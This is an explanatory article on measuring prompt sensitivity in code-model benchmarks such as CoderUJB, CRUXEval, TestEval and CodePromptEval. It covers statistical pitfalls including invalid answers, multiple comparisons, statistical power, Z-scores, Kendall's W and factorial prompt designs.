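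Miller suggests scoring each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct option, which removes prediction noise without repeated runs. This works for a yes-or-no task when the model gives its verdict immediately, without reasoning in text first. The probabilities are available for CodeLlama and StarCoderBase because their weights can be downloaded. Comparing only the two permitted options would also rule out invalid answers.

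Researchers sometimes try to remove the randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Miller advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at the new setting. At temperature zero, a question the model would get right 51% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a 49% question becomes one it always gets wrong. If the success rates range evenly from 0 to 1, this triples the variance due to the choice of questions. It can also change the average, raising the expected score from 67% to 75% if the success rates range evenly from one third to 1.

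A steady result over many runs can also be misleading, because every run uses the same questions. Wang points out that this is fine when only those questions matter, as for a learner driver whose test has a published list of questions. A team choosing a prompt for its own Java code also has to allow for data noise, the variation that comes from which questions happen to be in the benchmark.

Wang also lists prompt formatting and answer extraction among the sources of prediction noise. CoderUJB tests the prompt itself, but Zeng and colleagues could have worded it in many other ways. Running the same wording 20 times doesn't show how a model would score with a different one. Measuring that effect requires many templates, and researchers later tried 100 of them on defect detection.

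### Answers that the scoring program could not read

Zeng and colleagues offer invalid answers as an explanation for the lower accuracy with context. CodeLlama gave 32 invalid answers with the context prompt and two with one example. Each counted as wrong, so the context prompt lost points regardless of how accurate its valid answers were.

Replacing each invalid answer with a coin flip would add about 16 correct answers, which would raise the context score by 1.7 points to 50.3% and reduce the gap with four examples from 27 questions to 11. Any invalid answers under the four-example prompt would need the same correction, which would widen the gap again. The correction also reverses the comparison with one example. CodeLlama got 460 questions right with one example and 450 with context, but the corrected counts are 461 and 466.

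The effect is much larger for some of the other models. Unless marked otherwise, these results come from the context prompt, and the last column excludes invalid answers.

| Model | Correct | Invalid | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy on valid answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 483 | 0 | 52.16 | 52.16 |
| CodeLlama-13B, one example | 460 | 2 | 49.68 | 49.78 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 450 | 32 | 48.60 | 50.34 |
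| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 426 | 78 | 46.00 | 50.24 |
| CodeLlama-Instruct-13B | 411 | 140 | 44.38 | 52.29 |
| WizardCoder-15B | 307 | 308 | 33.15 | 49.68 |

The accuracies range over 19 points, but the range is less than 3 points on valid answers. WizardCoder-15B looks far worse than guessing, with a score about ten standard errors below 50% by the simple formula. That difference is highly significant, but it is almost no evidence of how well the model finds bugs, because WizardCoder-15B often failed to answer in a form the program could read. CodeLlama-Instruct-13B has the second-lowest accuracy in the table, yet it is level with GPT-4 on valid answers.

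Leaving out invalid answers is sometimes the wrong correction. A model may fail to give a clear verdict mainly on long or difficult functions, which leaves it with easier questions than other models. For a team that wants to put a bug detector into a build system, an unreadable answer is also a failure. Reporting the number of invalid answers alongside accuracy, as Zeng and colleagues did in their comparison of all the models, avoids having to choose whether to leave them out.

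StarCoderBase had no invalid answers under any of the three prompts, so this explanation can't apply to it. The gap between its best and worst prompts is still 2.5 points.

### The context prompt also had examples

For defect detection, the context prompt included two worked examples. Zeng and colleagues took the idea from multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, where examples show a base model that it should reply with one of the options. The experiment therefore compared context plus two examples with one or four examples and no context. If CodeLlama's score really did fall, the cause could be the added context or the change from four examples to two.

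A prompt with the same two examples and no context would separate the effect of the examples from that of the context. The examples should stay the same because their content can matter as well as their number. *On Selecting Few-Shot Examples for LLM-based Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) presents methods for choosing examples for a closely related task, detecting security flaws. The methods select code that resembles the function under test and cases that the model previously got wrong.

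A single example may also bias the model towards the one verdict it shows. In a balanced set, this bias would barely affect overall accuracy, because a model that answers "bug" more often gains accuracy on the faulty functions and loses about as much on the corrected ones. Measuring accuracy separately for the two groups would reveal the shift in its answers.

### The largest of several gaps

Three prompts and two models give six comparisons between prompts for the same model. CodeLlama's gap of 27 questions is the largest of the six, and the largest of several gaps tends to be big even when the prompt has no effect.

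The next largest gap is 23 questions, between StarCoderBase's scores with one example and with four. Neither prompt includes program context. StarCoderBase did better with one example, and CodeLlama with four. If gaps of this size reflect real effects, going from one example to four helps CodeLlama and harms StarCoderBase, and program context can't explain why.

The differences between the models' best and worst scores, 2.9 points for CodeLlama and 2.5 for StarCoderBase, are about what guessing would produce. If a model guessed independently on all 926 questions under each of three prompts, its best and worst scores would differ by 2.8 points on average.

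The usual 5% threshold is meant for one comparison, chosen in advance. In six independent comparisons with no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result would be 26%. The chance is somewhat lower here because the comparisons share scores. The Bonferroni correction accounts for multiple comparisons by dividing the threshold by their number, which lowers it to 0.83% for six. CodeLlama's gap would then pass McNemar's test only with fewer than about 105 disagreements. This correction is strict, and someone who had decided beforehand to test only context against four examples for CodeLlama would not need it.

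### "No detectable effect" and "no effect"

Program context may still affect defect detection. The confidence interval includes zero, but it also includes a loss of 7 points, which would matter to anyone choosing a prompt.

The experiment was unlikely to detect a small effect. With a standard error of 2.3 points, a difference has to reach about 4.6 points to be significant. If context really lowered CodeLlama's score by 3 points, a study of this size would get a significant result only about a quarter of the time. Those significant results would also overestimate the drop, since they would all be at least 4.6 points.

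A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect, and 80% is a common target. In an example with paired scores and no prediction noise, Miller finds that detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power takes 969 questions, and recommends at least 1,000 for new benchmarks. CoderUJB's defect-detection set is nearly that large, but single right-or-wrong answers vary more than the scores in the example. By the same formula, CoderUJB would need about 4,400 questions if CodeLlama's answers under the two prompts are unrelated, or 2,200 if Wang's rule of thumb holds.

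A claim of no effect needs different evidence. The researcher first decides how small a difference would be unimportant, say 2 points, and then shows that the whole confidence interval lies between −2 and 2. Even if the model got the same number of questions right with both prompts, the interval would be that narrow only if the results differed on fewer than about 90 of the 926 questions.

More questions might not have helped much with these models. Zeng and colleagues conclude that all the models they tested performed close to random guessing on defect detection. They suggest that most of the bugs are complex logic errors, which are hard to spot without understanding the whole project. Changing the prompt can do little to help or hurt a model that can't do the task with any prompt. A stronger model might use the fields and signatures to spot an error, so the same prompt change could have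 a clear effect.

Zeng and colleagues kept the context prompt as their standard for defect detection, partly because it was about as accurate as the few-shot prompts, and the results support that reasoning. They also expected the added context to help in later experiments, but this comparison doesn't test that.

### A procedure for small gaps

1. Multiply each percentage by the number of questions. If the results aren't close to whole numbers, check how many questions the study really scored.
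2. Find the score that guessing would earn and the number of invalid answers under each prompt. Recalculate the gap with invalid answers scored at the guessing rate.
3. Compute √(p(1 − p)/N) for each score, square both, add them and take the square root. Divide the gap by the result. Above 2, chance is an unlikely explanation, provided that the questions are independent.
4. If question-by-question results are available, count the disagreements and use McNemar's test. When questions come in groups, add up the changes within each group first. If only totals are available, work out how few disagreements the gap would need and consider whether that is plausible.
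5. Count the other comparisons that could have supplied the headline result, and raise the bar accordingly.
6. Look for anything else that changed between the prompts, such as the number of examples.
7. Report the gap with its confidence interval. For CodeLlama, this means a 2.9-point advantage for four examples, with an unpaired interval from −1.6 to 7.5.

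## One hundred wordings of the same prompt

CoderUJB's context prompt and few-shot prompts contained different information, so comparing them can't show how much wording and layout matter by themselves. To measure that, a researcher can run the benchmark with many templates that mean the same thing. Pan, Hu and colleagues did this in *Re-evaluating Code LLM Benchmarks Under Semantic Mutation* (2025), using eight code tasks, ten open models and 100 templates per task.

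Two of the tasks come from CRUXEval, where a model reads a short Python function and either predicts its output or finds an input that produces a given output. Four come from TestEval, where the model writes tests for a whole Python program or for one line, branch or path in it. The other two, detecting defects and writing tests from bug reports, come from CoderUJB. The models have 6.7 to 34 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and all are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

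### Making the templates

Pan and colleagues began by splitting each original template into parts by hand. This simplified template for predicting a function's output is adapted from their example:

```
You are given a Python function. Complete the assertion.
Put your answer in [ANS] and [/ANS] tags.

[PY]
def f(n):
    return n + 1
assert f(8) == ??
[/PY]
[ANS]
```

| Part | In this template | Possible change |
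|---|---|---|
| Text | "You are given" | "You will be given" |
| Tag | `ANS` | `Result` or `RESULT` |
| Format | square brackets around the tag | `###` in front of the tag |
| Delimiter | a line break after the tag | a line of backticks |

A program then picked a template and a type of change at random, and GPT-4o supplied the new wording or symbols. The altered template went back into the pool, where the program could pick it again, so changes accumulated. The average template ended up about four or five changes from the original, depending on the task.

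Some changes break a reference elsewhere in the template. For example, if `ANS` becomes `RESULT`, the instruction to use `ANS` tags has to change too. The program checked for such mismatches and used GPT-4o to repair them. The program also rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning too much, and the researchers checked the rest. No change added or removed a part, so every template kept the same structure.

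### What small edits did to the scores

Pan and colleagues give examples in which one or two edits moved a score a long way. These are some of them, with scores as proportions:

| Task | Edit | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | "Question" and "Answer" to lower case | CodeLlama-34B | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Defect detection | options A and B to Alpha and Beta | Llama 3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.58 |
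| Defect detection | options A and B to Alpha and Beta | CodeGemma-7B | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Tests for a path | "Your test method should begin with" to "Initiate your test method with" | CodeLlama-13B | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Tests for a path | the same edit | Mistral-7B | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Tests for a program | "Program under test" to capitals | CodeGemma-7B | 0.25 | 0.38 |

The first example is weaker evidence that trivial edits matter than it appears. To save computing time, the study used only the first 100 questions of every task except the two from CRUXEval, so CodeLlama-34B's gain was only 12 questions, or 1.7 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent. Wrapping the section headings in odd punctuation also raised its score to 0.55. It's hard to see why lower-case letters and stray punctuation should both help a model find bugs. More likely, the original template's score of 0.43 was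 unusually low. It was about two standard deviations below the average of the 100 templates, so most edits would have looked like improvements.

CodeLlama-13B's score for writing tests for a path fell from 0.78 to 0.46 after the prompt was reworded. The drop is unlikely to be chance, because it is nearly five standard errors and the model ran at temperature zero. Mistral-7B scored slightly higher with the same rewording, so the new wording isn't worse for every model.

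### The best of a hundred scores

To summarise such changes, Pan and colleagues define maximum performance improvement as the gap between the best template's score and the original's, divided by the original's. A rise from 0.43 to 0.55 is 12 percentage points but an improvement of 28%. They report that the maximum improvement exceeded 10% in 39% of the 80 pairs of a model and a task. The values in their chart give 30 pairs, or 37.5%, distributed as follows:

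| Task | Questions | Models improving by over 10% | Median improvement (%) | Largest improvement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval, find an input | 800 | 2 of 10 | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| CRUXEval, predict the output | 800 | 1 of 10 | 4.2 | 12.8 |
| TestEval, whole program | 100 | 3 of 10 | 3.8 | 166.3 |
| TestEval, line | 100 | 3 of 10 | 4.2 | 53.4 |
| TestEval, branch | 100 | 4 of 10 | 5.4 | 102.9 |
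| TestEval, path | 100 | 3 of 10 | 3.3 | 58.8 |
| Defect detection | 100 | 9 of 10 | 31.9 | 41.9 |
| Tests from bug reports | 100 | 5 of 10 | 10.4 | 28.2 |

Defect detection contributes most to the total, but guessing could produce nearly all of its improvements. Suppose a model guesses the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions with each of 100 templates. Its scores will average 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and the best will typically be 62 or 63. That is an improvement of 25% over an original score of 50, even though the templates make no difference. We can work out from the published figures that the best templates scored 60 for CodeLlama-34B, 66 for Llama 3.1-8B and 58 for CodeGemma-7B. Zeng and colleagues had already found that models did little better than guessing on this task.

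In TestEval, two models account for eight of the 13 improvements above 10%. When writing tests for a whole program, Mistral-7B rose from 0.32 with the original template to about 0.77 with the best one, and CodeGemma-7B rose from 0.25 to about 0.67. These differences are far too large to be noise, but they may partly reflect answers that the harness couldn't parse. Pan and colleagues inspected samples of the extracted answers and fixed a few errors in the extraction code. They still counted an answer with the wrong tag as a failure, because the model hadn't followed the instructions, and they don't report how many answers failed this way under each template.

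The CRUXEval results are more reliable because they come from 800 questions with ten answers each. Only three of the 20 improvements exceed 10%, and most are below 5%. Even these are somewhat inflated, since the best of 100 noisy scores partly reflects luck. In the study's opening example, CodeLlama-7B's scores on one of these tasks ranged from 5.4% below the original to 11% above it.

### Why the Z-score doesn't measure sensitivity

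Pan and colleagues also report a Z-score for each model and task:

Z = (original template's score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

They treat a Z-score above 1 or below -1 as a substantial variation, and 24% of the pairs have one. But the Z-score measures how unusual the original template's score is among the 100, not how widely the scores vary. If all 100 scores fell within a tenth of a point, the original could still have a Z-score of 2. Conversely, Mistral-7B's Z-score for whole-program tests is only 0.03, so the original template was almost exactly average, yet the best template more than doubled the score.

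If the original template's score were drawn at random from a normal distribution, its Z-score would be above 1 or below -1 about 32% of the time. The observed rate is lower, at 24%, so the original templates look fairly typical of their sets.

The same problem affects the study's conclusion that a model's ability doesn't reliably predict its sensitivity. Pan and colleagues reached it by correlating average scores with Z-scores, which don't measure sensitivity. To test it, they would need to correlate average scores with the standard deviation itself.

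### Whether the models keep their order

Readers often use a benchmark to choose between models. If a new template raises every score by five points, their choice stays the same. Pan and colleagues therefore ranked the models under each template and measured how well the 100 rankings agreed, using Kendall's W, a statistic that the British statistician Maurice Kendall helped to develop:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

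Here m is the number of templates and n is the number of models. Each model's ranks are added up across all templates, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. W is 1 if every template ranks the models in the same order, and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated.

Suppose four templates are used to rank three models. Model A always comes first, while B and C each come second twice and third twice. The rank totals are 4, 10 and 10, with an average of 8, so the squared deviations sum to S = 16 + 4 + 4 = 24. W is then 12 × 24 / (16 × 24) = 0.75. The rankings give no basis for choosing between B and C, even though this value sounds like good agreement.

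The study's results show the same pattern. The number of models is in brackets.

| Task | All models (10) | CodeLlama (3) | Llama 3 and 3.1 (2) | Qwen (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval, find an input | .92 | .83 | .92 | 1.0 |
| CRUXEval, predict the output | .90 | .92 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TestEval, whole program | .91 | .61 | .81 | .96 |
| TestEval, line | .83 | .87 | .49 | .88 |
| TestEval, branch | .86 | .89 | .74 | 1.0 |
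| TestEval, path | .92 | .91 | .88 | 1.0 |
| Defect detection | .30 | .01 | .49 | .23 |
| Tests from bug reports | .94 | .49 | .06 | .71 |

Across all ten models, W is between .83 and .94 for every task except defect detection. Pan and colleagues suggest that the models differ so much in ability that rewording seldom changes their order. Agreement is often lower within a family, where the models are more alike.

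In defect detection, W for the three CodeLlama models (7, 13 and 34 billion parameters) is .01. One hundred random orderings would give the same value on average, as would be expected if all three models were guessing. The ten-model value of .30 is well above the random level, but it doesn't prove that some models are better at finding bugs. All the templates used the same 100 questions, so a model that tended to give one answer would rank high every time if that answer happened to be correct for enough of them.

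When only two models are compared, a low W can suggest more disagreement between templates than there is. With no ties, W equals (2p − 1)², where p is the share of templates under which the first model leads. A value of .49 means one model led under 85 of the 100 templates. For Llama 3 and 3.1 on tests from bug reports, W is .06 and the split is about 62 to 38, so a single template would be a poor way to decide between them.

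### Whether models share their best templates

Pan and colleagues conclude that good templates don't transfer well between models, which makes it harder to avoid some of these problems by using one template for every model. They listed the best templates for each model and compared pairs of lists by intersection over union, the number of templates on both lists divided by the number on either. For lists of the top 20, the average overlap ranged from .11 to .21, depending on the task.

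Two lists of 20 templates drawn at random from 100 would share four on average, an overlap of .11. The observed range corresponds to about four to seven shared templates, so the overlap is close to chance in some tasks and modest in the rest.

Different wordings may well work best for different models, but noise also reduces the overlap between their top-20 lists. If a model is guessing, its top 20 will be random and will change on a second run. Running each model twice and comparing the two lists would show how much overlap is possible. Without that baseline, the CRUXEval overlap of .16 is the better evidence of a real difference between models, because CRUXEval scores are less noisy.

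### Repeating the runs at five temperatures

CRUXEval's standard settings use a temperature of 0.8, so its scores also vary with random sampling. Pan and colleagues reran the output-prediction task at five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, five times each. They used analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation among repeated runs of the same setup. The ratio of the two, called F, is close to 1 when the grouping makes no difference.

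The F statistic for templates ranged from 56 for CodeLlama-13B to 6,888 for CodeQwen-7B, and every value was statistically significant. Temperature had a larger effect for every model, with F between 3,238 and 26,664. The two effects were nearly independent.

F rises with the number of runs, so it doesn't directly measure the size of the differences between templates. With 25 runs per template, √((F − 1)/25) is roughly the standard deviation of the real differences between templates divided by that of the noise in a single run. This ratio is about 1.5 for CodeLlama-13B and 17 for CodeQwen-7B. Maximum improvement doesn't measure losses, which probably made up most of CodeQwen-7B's variation. The best template improved its score by only 5%, so some templates probably did much worse than the original.

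These reruns are the study's best evidence that wording has a real effect on a code task. But they all used the same 800 functions, so they don't show whether the same templates would do best on new functions.

### Three more models, ten templates

Pan and colleagues ran a smaller test on GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in text before answering. They used ten templates per task, favouring those that had changed the open models' scores the most. On the six CRUXEval and TestEval tasks, the best template improved on the original by at most 2.3% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 4.2% for DeepSeek-R1. On the two CoderUJB tasks, the improvements ranged from 8% to 116%.

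They conclude that these models are sensitive too, partly because 33% of the Z-scores were beyond 1, but random draws would again produce about that share. The small improvements suggest that the three models handled most of the rewording well, although large drops could have gone unnoticed.

In defect detection, the original template scored below the average of the ten for all three models, by 1.0 to 2.2 standard deviations. This may be a real weakness of that template. One possible cause is invalid answers, which lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's score in the original CoderUJB study.

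### Earlier experiments with colons, capitals and JSON

Pan and colleagues were following up *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), which had found much larger effects. In it, Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the separators, spacing, capitals and numbering in few-shot prompts for 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks, none of them about code generation. Trying ten formats per task, they found a median gap of 7.5 percentage points between the best format and the worst. For LLaMA-2-13B, the gap was as large as 76 points. In a wider search of 320 formats, they found gaps of up to 88 points for LLaMA-2-70B and a median gap of 6.4 points for GPT-3.5. In one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

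The rankings also changed. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points under one format, the other had a 14% chance of leading by at least 2 points under a different format. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 questions, so two researchers who each tested a different format could have reported opposite results.

He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, made broader changes. They wrote the same prompts as plain text, as Markdown with headings, and in JSON and YAML, two formats that programs use to store structured data. These are the pass@1 scores on HumanEval, in percent:

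| Layout | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4-32k | GPT-4-1106-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 40.24 | 76.22 | 82.93 |
| Markdown | 54.27 | 75.61 | 86.59 |
| YAML | 42.68 | 68.29 | 85.37 |
| JSON | 59.76 | 21.95 | 86.59 |

JSON was the best layout for GPT-3.5-turbo and by far the worst for GPT-4-32k. The score of the newest of the three models, GPT-4-1106-preview, varied by less than 4 points, or about six of the 164 problems, and the difference was not quite significant.

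According to the paper's abstract, GPT-3.5-turbo's performance varied by up to 40% in a code translation task. But the largest translation gap in the detailed results is 18%, from 66.5 to 78.4 for Java to C#. Those scores are in BLEU, which measures how closely the text matches a reference translation and doesn't test whether the program works.

It is hard to change a prompt's layout without also changing its content. For one task, finding names in financial documents, the plain-text prompt printed in the paper includes a short sample of the answer format and a rule for documents without names, but the YAML prompt has neither. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst with YAML, so the missing instructions could explain part of the gap. Both GPT-4 models did best with YAML, which suggests that they didn't need those instructions.

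### How much of the effect comes from scoring

He et al. found that GPT-4-32k's score fell to 21.95% with JSON because the model usually explained its reasoning in plain text and then stopped without writing any code. The score is therefore a poor measure of how well the model can program.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring causes much of the reported prompt sensitivity. They tested seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks of general knowledge, reading and mathematics, with 12 prompt templates each. They scored most of the answers both by the usual rules and by asking another language model whether the answer matched the correct one.

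On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judged the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The rankings of the four open models also became much more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from .30 to .92. Human annotators checked samples from every benchmark and mostly agreed with the judge.

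The results from Sclar and colleagues partly support this argument. When they required the output to begin with the expected answer, 24% of single edits moved accuracy by at least 5 points. When they compared the model's probabilities for the permitted answers, the share fell to 11%. The second method can't produce an unreadable answer, so readability doesn't explain the remaining effect or the colon example, which used the same method.

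Hua and colleagues also count this probability method as rigid scoring, since the model might have expressed the right answer in other words. That objection is strongest for instruction-tuned models, which tend to answer in sentences. The dispute is still unresolved for base models, which Sclar and colleagues mostly used.

For code, the argument applies to only some steps of the scoring. Any function that behaves correctly passes the tests, whatever its style or variable names, so no judge is needed to recognise a paraphrase. The tests are similar in this way to the software Hua and colleagues used to score MATH, which recognises equivalent formulas and gave results about as stable across templates as the judge's. But a rigid extraction rule can still turn a harmless change of layout into a failure. A more tolerant rule would prevent that, though it wouldn't have helped GPT-4-32k, which hadn't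 written a function.

The average can also stay steady while individual answers change. In the human check by Hua and colleagues, 73% of the questions had the same result under all 12 templates, but only 52% did on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The rest changed between right and wrong, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

### Results from 2026

*When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* tests newer models and scores their code by running it. Adding typing errors and stray syntax to the prompts lowered the average score of ten models by 1.5 points on HumanEval and 0.4 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems with longer descriptions. GPT-5-mini lost 3.0 points on HumanEval but gained 0.7 on LiveCodeBench. Claude Sonnet 4 lost nothing on HumanEval and 0.4 points on LiveCodeBench.

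Vaguer wording lowered scores more, but only on HumanEval, where the average loss was 7.1 points compared with 0.2 on LiveCodeBench. Longer descriptions usually state a requirement in several places, so a model can recover what one vague phrase leaves out. For Claude Sonnet 4, rewriting the HumanEval descriptions while keeping the function names raised the score by 0.6 points, and renaming the functions and other identifiers then lowered it by 7.3. A name such as `intersperse` describes what the function does, so replacing it also removes information.

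With vaguer wording, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 52 LiveCodeBench problems it had failed before and failed 64 it had solved. Its result changed on 116 of 1,055 problems, but its score fell by only about one point. McNemar's test gives a z of 1.1 for the drop, well within the range of chance.

In *PromptResponse*, Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026) repeated the comparison of layouts on HumanEval with GPT-4o, running each version of each problem ten times. JSON, Markdown and YAML raised the score only slightly over the original. The score fell significantly when another language model rewrote the descriptions to improve them. Automatic rewriting can evidently damage a prompt, which is a reason to check the meaning of machine-made templates, as Pan and colleagues did.

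*Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) tested 11 models on writing database queries from a description of the database in one of four layouts. Average accuracy across the layouts ranged from 72.3% to 75.4%, and the differences were not significant. The gap between a model's best and worst layouts was 1.8 points for GPT-5.2, 5.4 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 20.1 for the open model Llama 4 Maverick. The experiment had roughly 100 queries for each combination of model, layout and way of supplying the description, so gaps of 5 or even 10 points could be noise, but a 20-point gap is less likely to be.

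In longer coding jobs, the variation between runs can be much larger than the effect of format. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) reports 15 trials in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote software from design notes in several formats. Average scores by format ranged from 8.33 to 8.50, but two trials with the same diagram format scored 9.50 and 7.25. With so few trials per format, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate difference.

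Small models remain much more sensitive to wording. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on many wordings of the same tasks to teach them to ignore the wording. Performance still differed by 40% to 57% between the best and worst templates. The tasks were not about code. The main measure was word overlap with a reference answer, so rigid scoring may account for part of this gap.

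Base models can also depend heavily on layout when they work as agents, choosing actions and reading the results over many steps. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026), the base model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had a pass@1 of 4.33% when the whole exchange was in JSON, and 33.00% with Markdown for the reasoning and XML tags around the actions. MiMo-V2.5-Base went from 14.67% to 42.00% with the same change. Both scores rose by more than 27 points, but MiMo's lead over Qwen shrank only from about 10 points to 9.

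## Thirty-two combinations of examples, signatures and other prompt parts

Khojah and colleagues designed an experiment to measure how much adding a single detail to a prompt helps, and whether it still helps when the prompt already contains other details. The other two studies can't show either, because CoderUJB's prompts differed in several ways at once and the 100 templates from Pan and colleagues all carried the same information.

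The CodePromptEval benchmark has 221 Python functions from open-source projects. It started with 230 functions from CoderEval, but nine were dropped because their reference solutions failed their own tests. GPT-4o, Llama3-70B and Mistral-22B, all instruction-tuned, generated code for the functions. All three models date from 2024 and are far behind the best models of late 2026.

### Five parts to switch on or off

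This is the published example prompt, reworded, with labels added:

```
Instruction:  Reply with a Python function in one code block.
Persona:      You are a developer who writes simple, clean code
              that is easy to maintain.
Reasoning:    Think carefully and explain your answer step by step.
Task:         Convert nanoseconds to a time in fixed format.
Examples:     4523 and 3600 give 01:15:23+01:00.
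              4523605 and None give "01:15:23".
Signature:    def hydrate_time(nanoseconds, tz=None)
Packages:     You can use time, pytz and datetime, but need not.
```

The instruction and the task appear in every prompt. The researchers switched the other five parts on or off in every combination, which gives 2⁵ = 32 prompts per function and 7,072 in all. Each model answered every prompt three times.

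The examples are input-output pairs, which the study calls "few-shot". The researchers wrote two by hand for each function, one for a typical case and one for an edge case. Here, both the pairs and the signature show that the time zone can be missing.

The example pairs can be wrong. In this prompt, 01:15:23 is 4,523 seconds or 4,523,605 milliseconds, but the task asks for nanoseconds. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) reused the benchmark and removed three tasks whose examples contained wrong information or didn't specify an input and output.

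### Why test every combination

A smaller experiment would compare a bare prompt with five others that each add one part. It would measure the effect of each part alone but couldn't show whether two parts prevent the same mistakes. If the signature and the examples both prevent a particular mistake, adding one to a prompt that already has the other won't help with that mistake.

When the effect of one part depends on whether another is present, statisticians call this an interaction. For examples and signatures, it is

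interaction = (both − signature only) − (examples only − neither)

The preprint by Khojah and colleagues reports scores for all 32 combinations, with one run per prompt. GPT-4o scored 47.5% with neither examples nor a signature, 52.9% with examples alone, 54.8% with the signature alone and 57.9% with both. Examples added 5.4 points without the signature but only 3.1 with it, so the interaction is −2.3 points. If the separate gains had added up, the score with both would have been 60.2%.

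An interaction of 2.3 points amounts to only five functions, which is weak evidence. But the experiment repeats this comparison eight times, once for each combination of the other three prompt parts. Averaged over all eight, examples added 3.9 points without a signature and 2.0 with one. The averages were 6.4 and 3.6 points for Llama3, and 2.1 and −0.2 for Mistral. For all three models, examples added less when the prompt also had a signature.

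This design, which tests every combination, is called full factorial. It also uses the data efficiently, because the effect of each part can be measured across 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in that part.

### What each part was worth

Averaging over those 16 pairs in the preprint gives these changes in pass@1, in percentage points:

| Added part | GPT-4o | Llama3-70B | Mistral-22B |
|---|---|---|---|
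| Signature | +5.8 | +3.8 | +4.3 |
| Examples | +3.0 | +5.0 | +0.9 |
| Package list | +0.5 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Persona | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.8 |

Adding the signature raised the score in all 48 comparisons, 16 for each model. Adding examples raised it in 15 of 16 for GPT-4o, all 16 for Llama3 and only eight for Mistral. In the statistical analysis by Khojah and colleagues, signatures also had the clearest effect. Examples significantly helped GPT-4o and Llama3 but not Mistral, and the other three parts had no significant effect on any model. For Llama3, though, examples raised the score more on average than a signature did.

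In the final version of the study, which averages three runs, GPT-4o scored highest, at 57.5%, with a prompt that combined the signature and examples. It scored lowest, at 47.1%, with a prompt that had only the step-by-step instruction.

Combining more parts rarely helped. In the preprint, GPT-4o solved one more function with all five parts than with the signature alone, and Mistral solved four fewer. Llama3 was an exception and solved nine more, but it did equally well with only the signature, examples and package list.

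Khojah and colleagues also point to an interaction in which the package list and the step-by-step instruction each lowered GPT-4o's score when used alone, but raised it slightly when both were added to a signature. In the preprint, the losses were two and three functions, and the gain was one. Five prompt parts have 26 possible interactions, so chance alone would probably produce a few patterns of this size.

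The results also depend on how the researchers worded each part. They first wrote that the function "uses" the listed packages, and the models used packages they didn't need. The models did this less when the researchers wrote instead that the function has access to the packages. The researchers tested only one final wording of each part, so a different persona, for example, might have had a different effect.

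The persona is meant to make the code easy to maintain, so passing tests may be the wrong measure of the persona's value. Among the functions that passed, those from prompts with a persona, step-by-step reasoning or a package list generally had fewer style problems. When the prompt had only examples, 71% of GPT-4o's passing functions lacked a descriptive docstring, compared with 22% when it had those three parts instead.

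### How a signature prevents failures

The researchers recorded the first error in each function that failed. These are GPT-4o's errors in the preprint, converted from percentages to numbers of functions, so the totals can be one short:

| First error | Neither signature, examples nor other parts | Signature only | Examples only | Package list only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result | 34 | 43 | 31 | 44 |
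| Wrong type or arguments | 33 | 13 | 33 | 37 |
| Missing attribute | 13 | 24 | 14 | 11 |
| Failed import | 29 | 9 | 18 | 16 |
| Other | 6 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The signature prevents many type errors that occur before the function's logic runs because its arguments don't match those in the tests. The function's name in the signature helps little, because in the final version of the study the harness corrects the name before testing.

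With the signature, GPT-4o had 20 fewer type errors and 20 fewer import errors, but only 16 fewer failures overall. Many functions that no longer crashed for these reasons failed in other ways. For example, missing-attribute errors rose. This could be because a signature that includes `self` shows that the function belongs to a class, so the model uses the class's attributes but gets their names wrong. Of the 221 functions, 144 depend on other code in their class, file or project, and none of the five prompt parts includes that code.

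The package list also prevented import errors, but more functions then returned wrong results, and the total number of failures rose by two. When the list named a package from the project itself, it sometimes led models to try to import functions that the package didn't contain.

Examples alone didn't reduce GPT-4o's type errors in this run. Khojah and colleagues inspected 40 failed functions that had passed with at least one other prompt, and found that examples mostly helped by clarifying edge cases and the format of inputs and outputs. Examples therefore improved scores partly because the original questions left some of these details unclear.

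### Two ways to misread a ten-point range

The gap between GPT-4o's best and worst prompts is 10.4 points, but the prompts differ by more than examples. The best prompt also has a signature, and the worst has a step-by-step instruction. In the original three-run data that Rudyk and colleagues re-examined, adding only examples raised GPT-4o's score from 47.5% to 51.7%, or 4.2 points.

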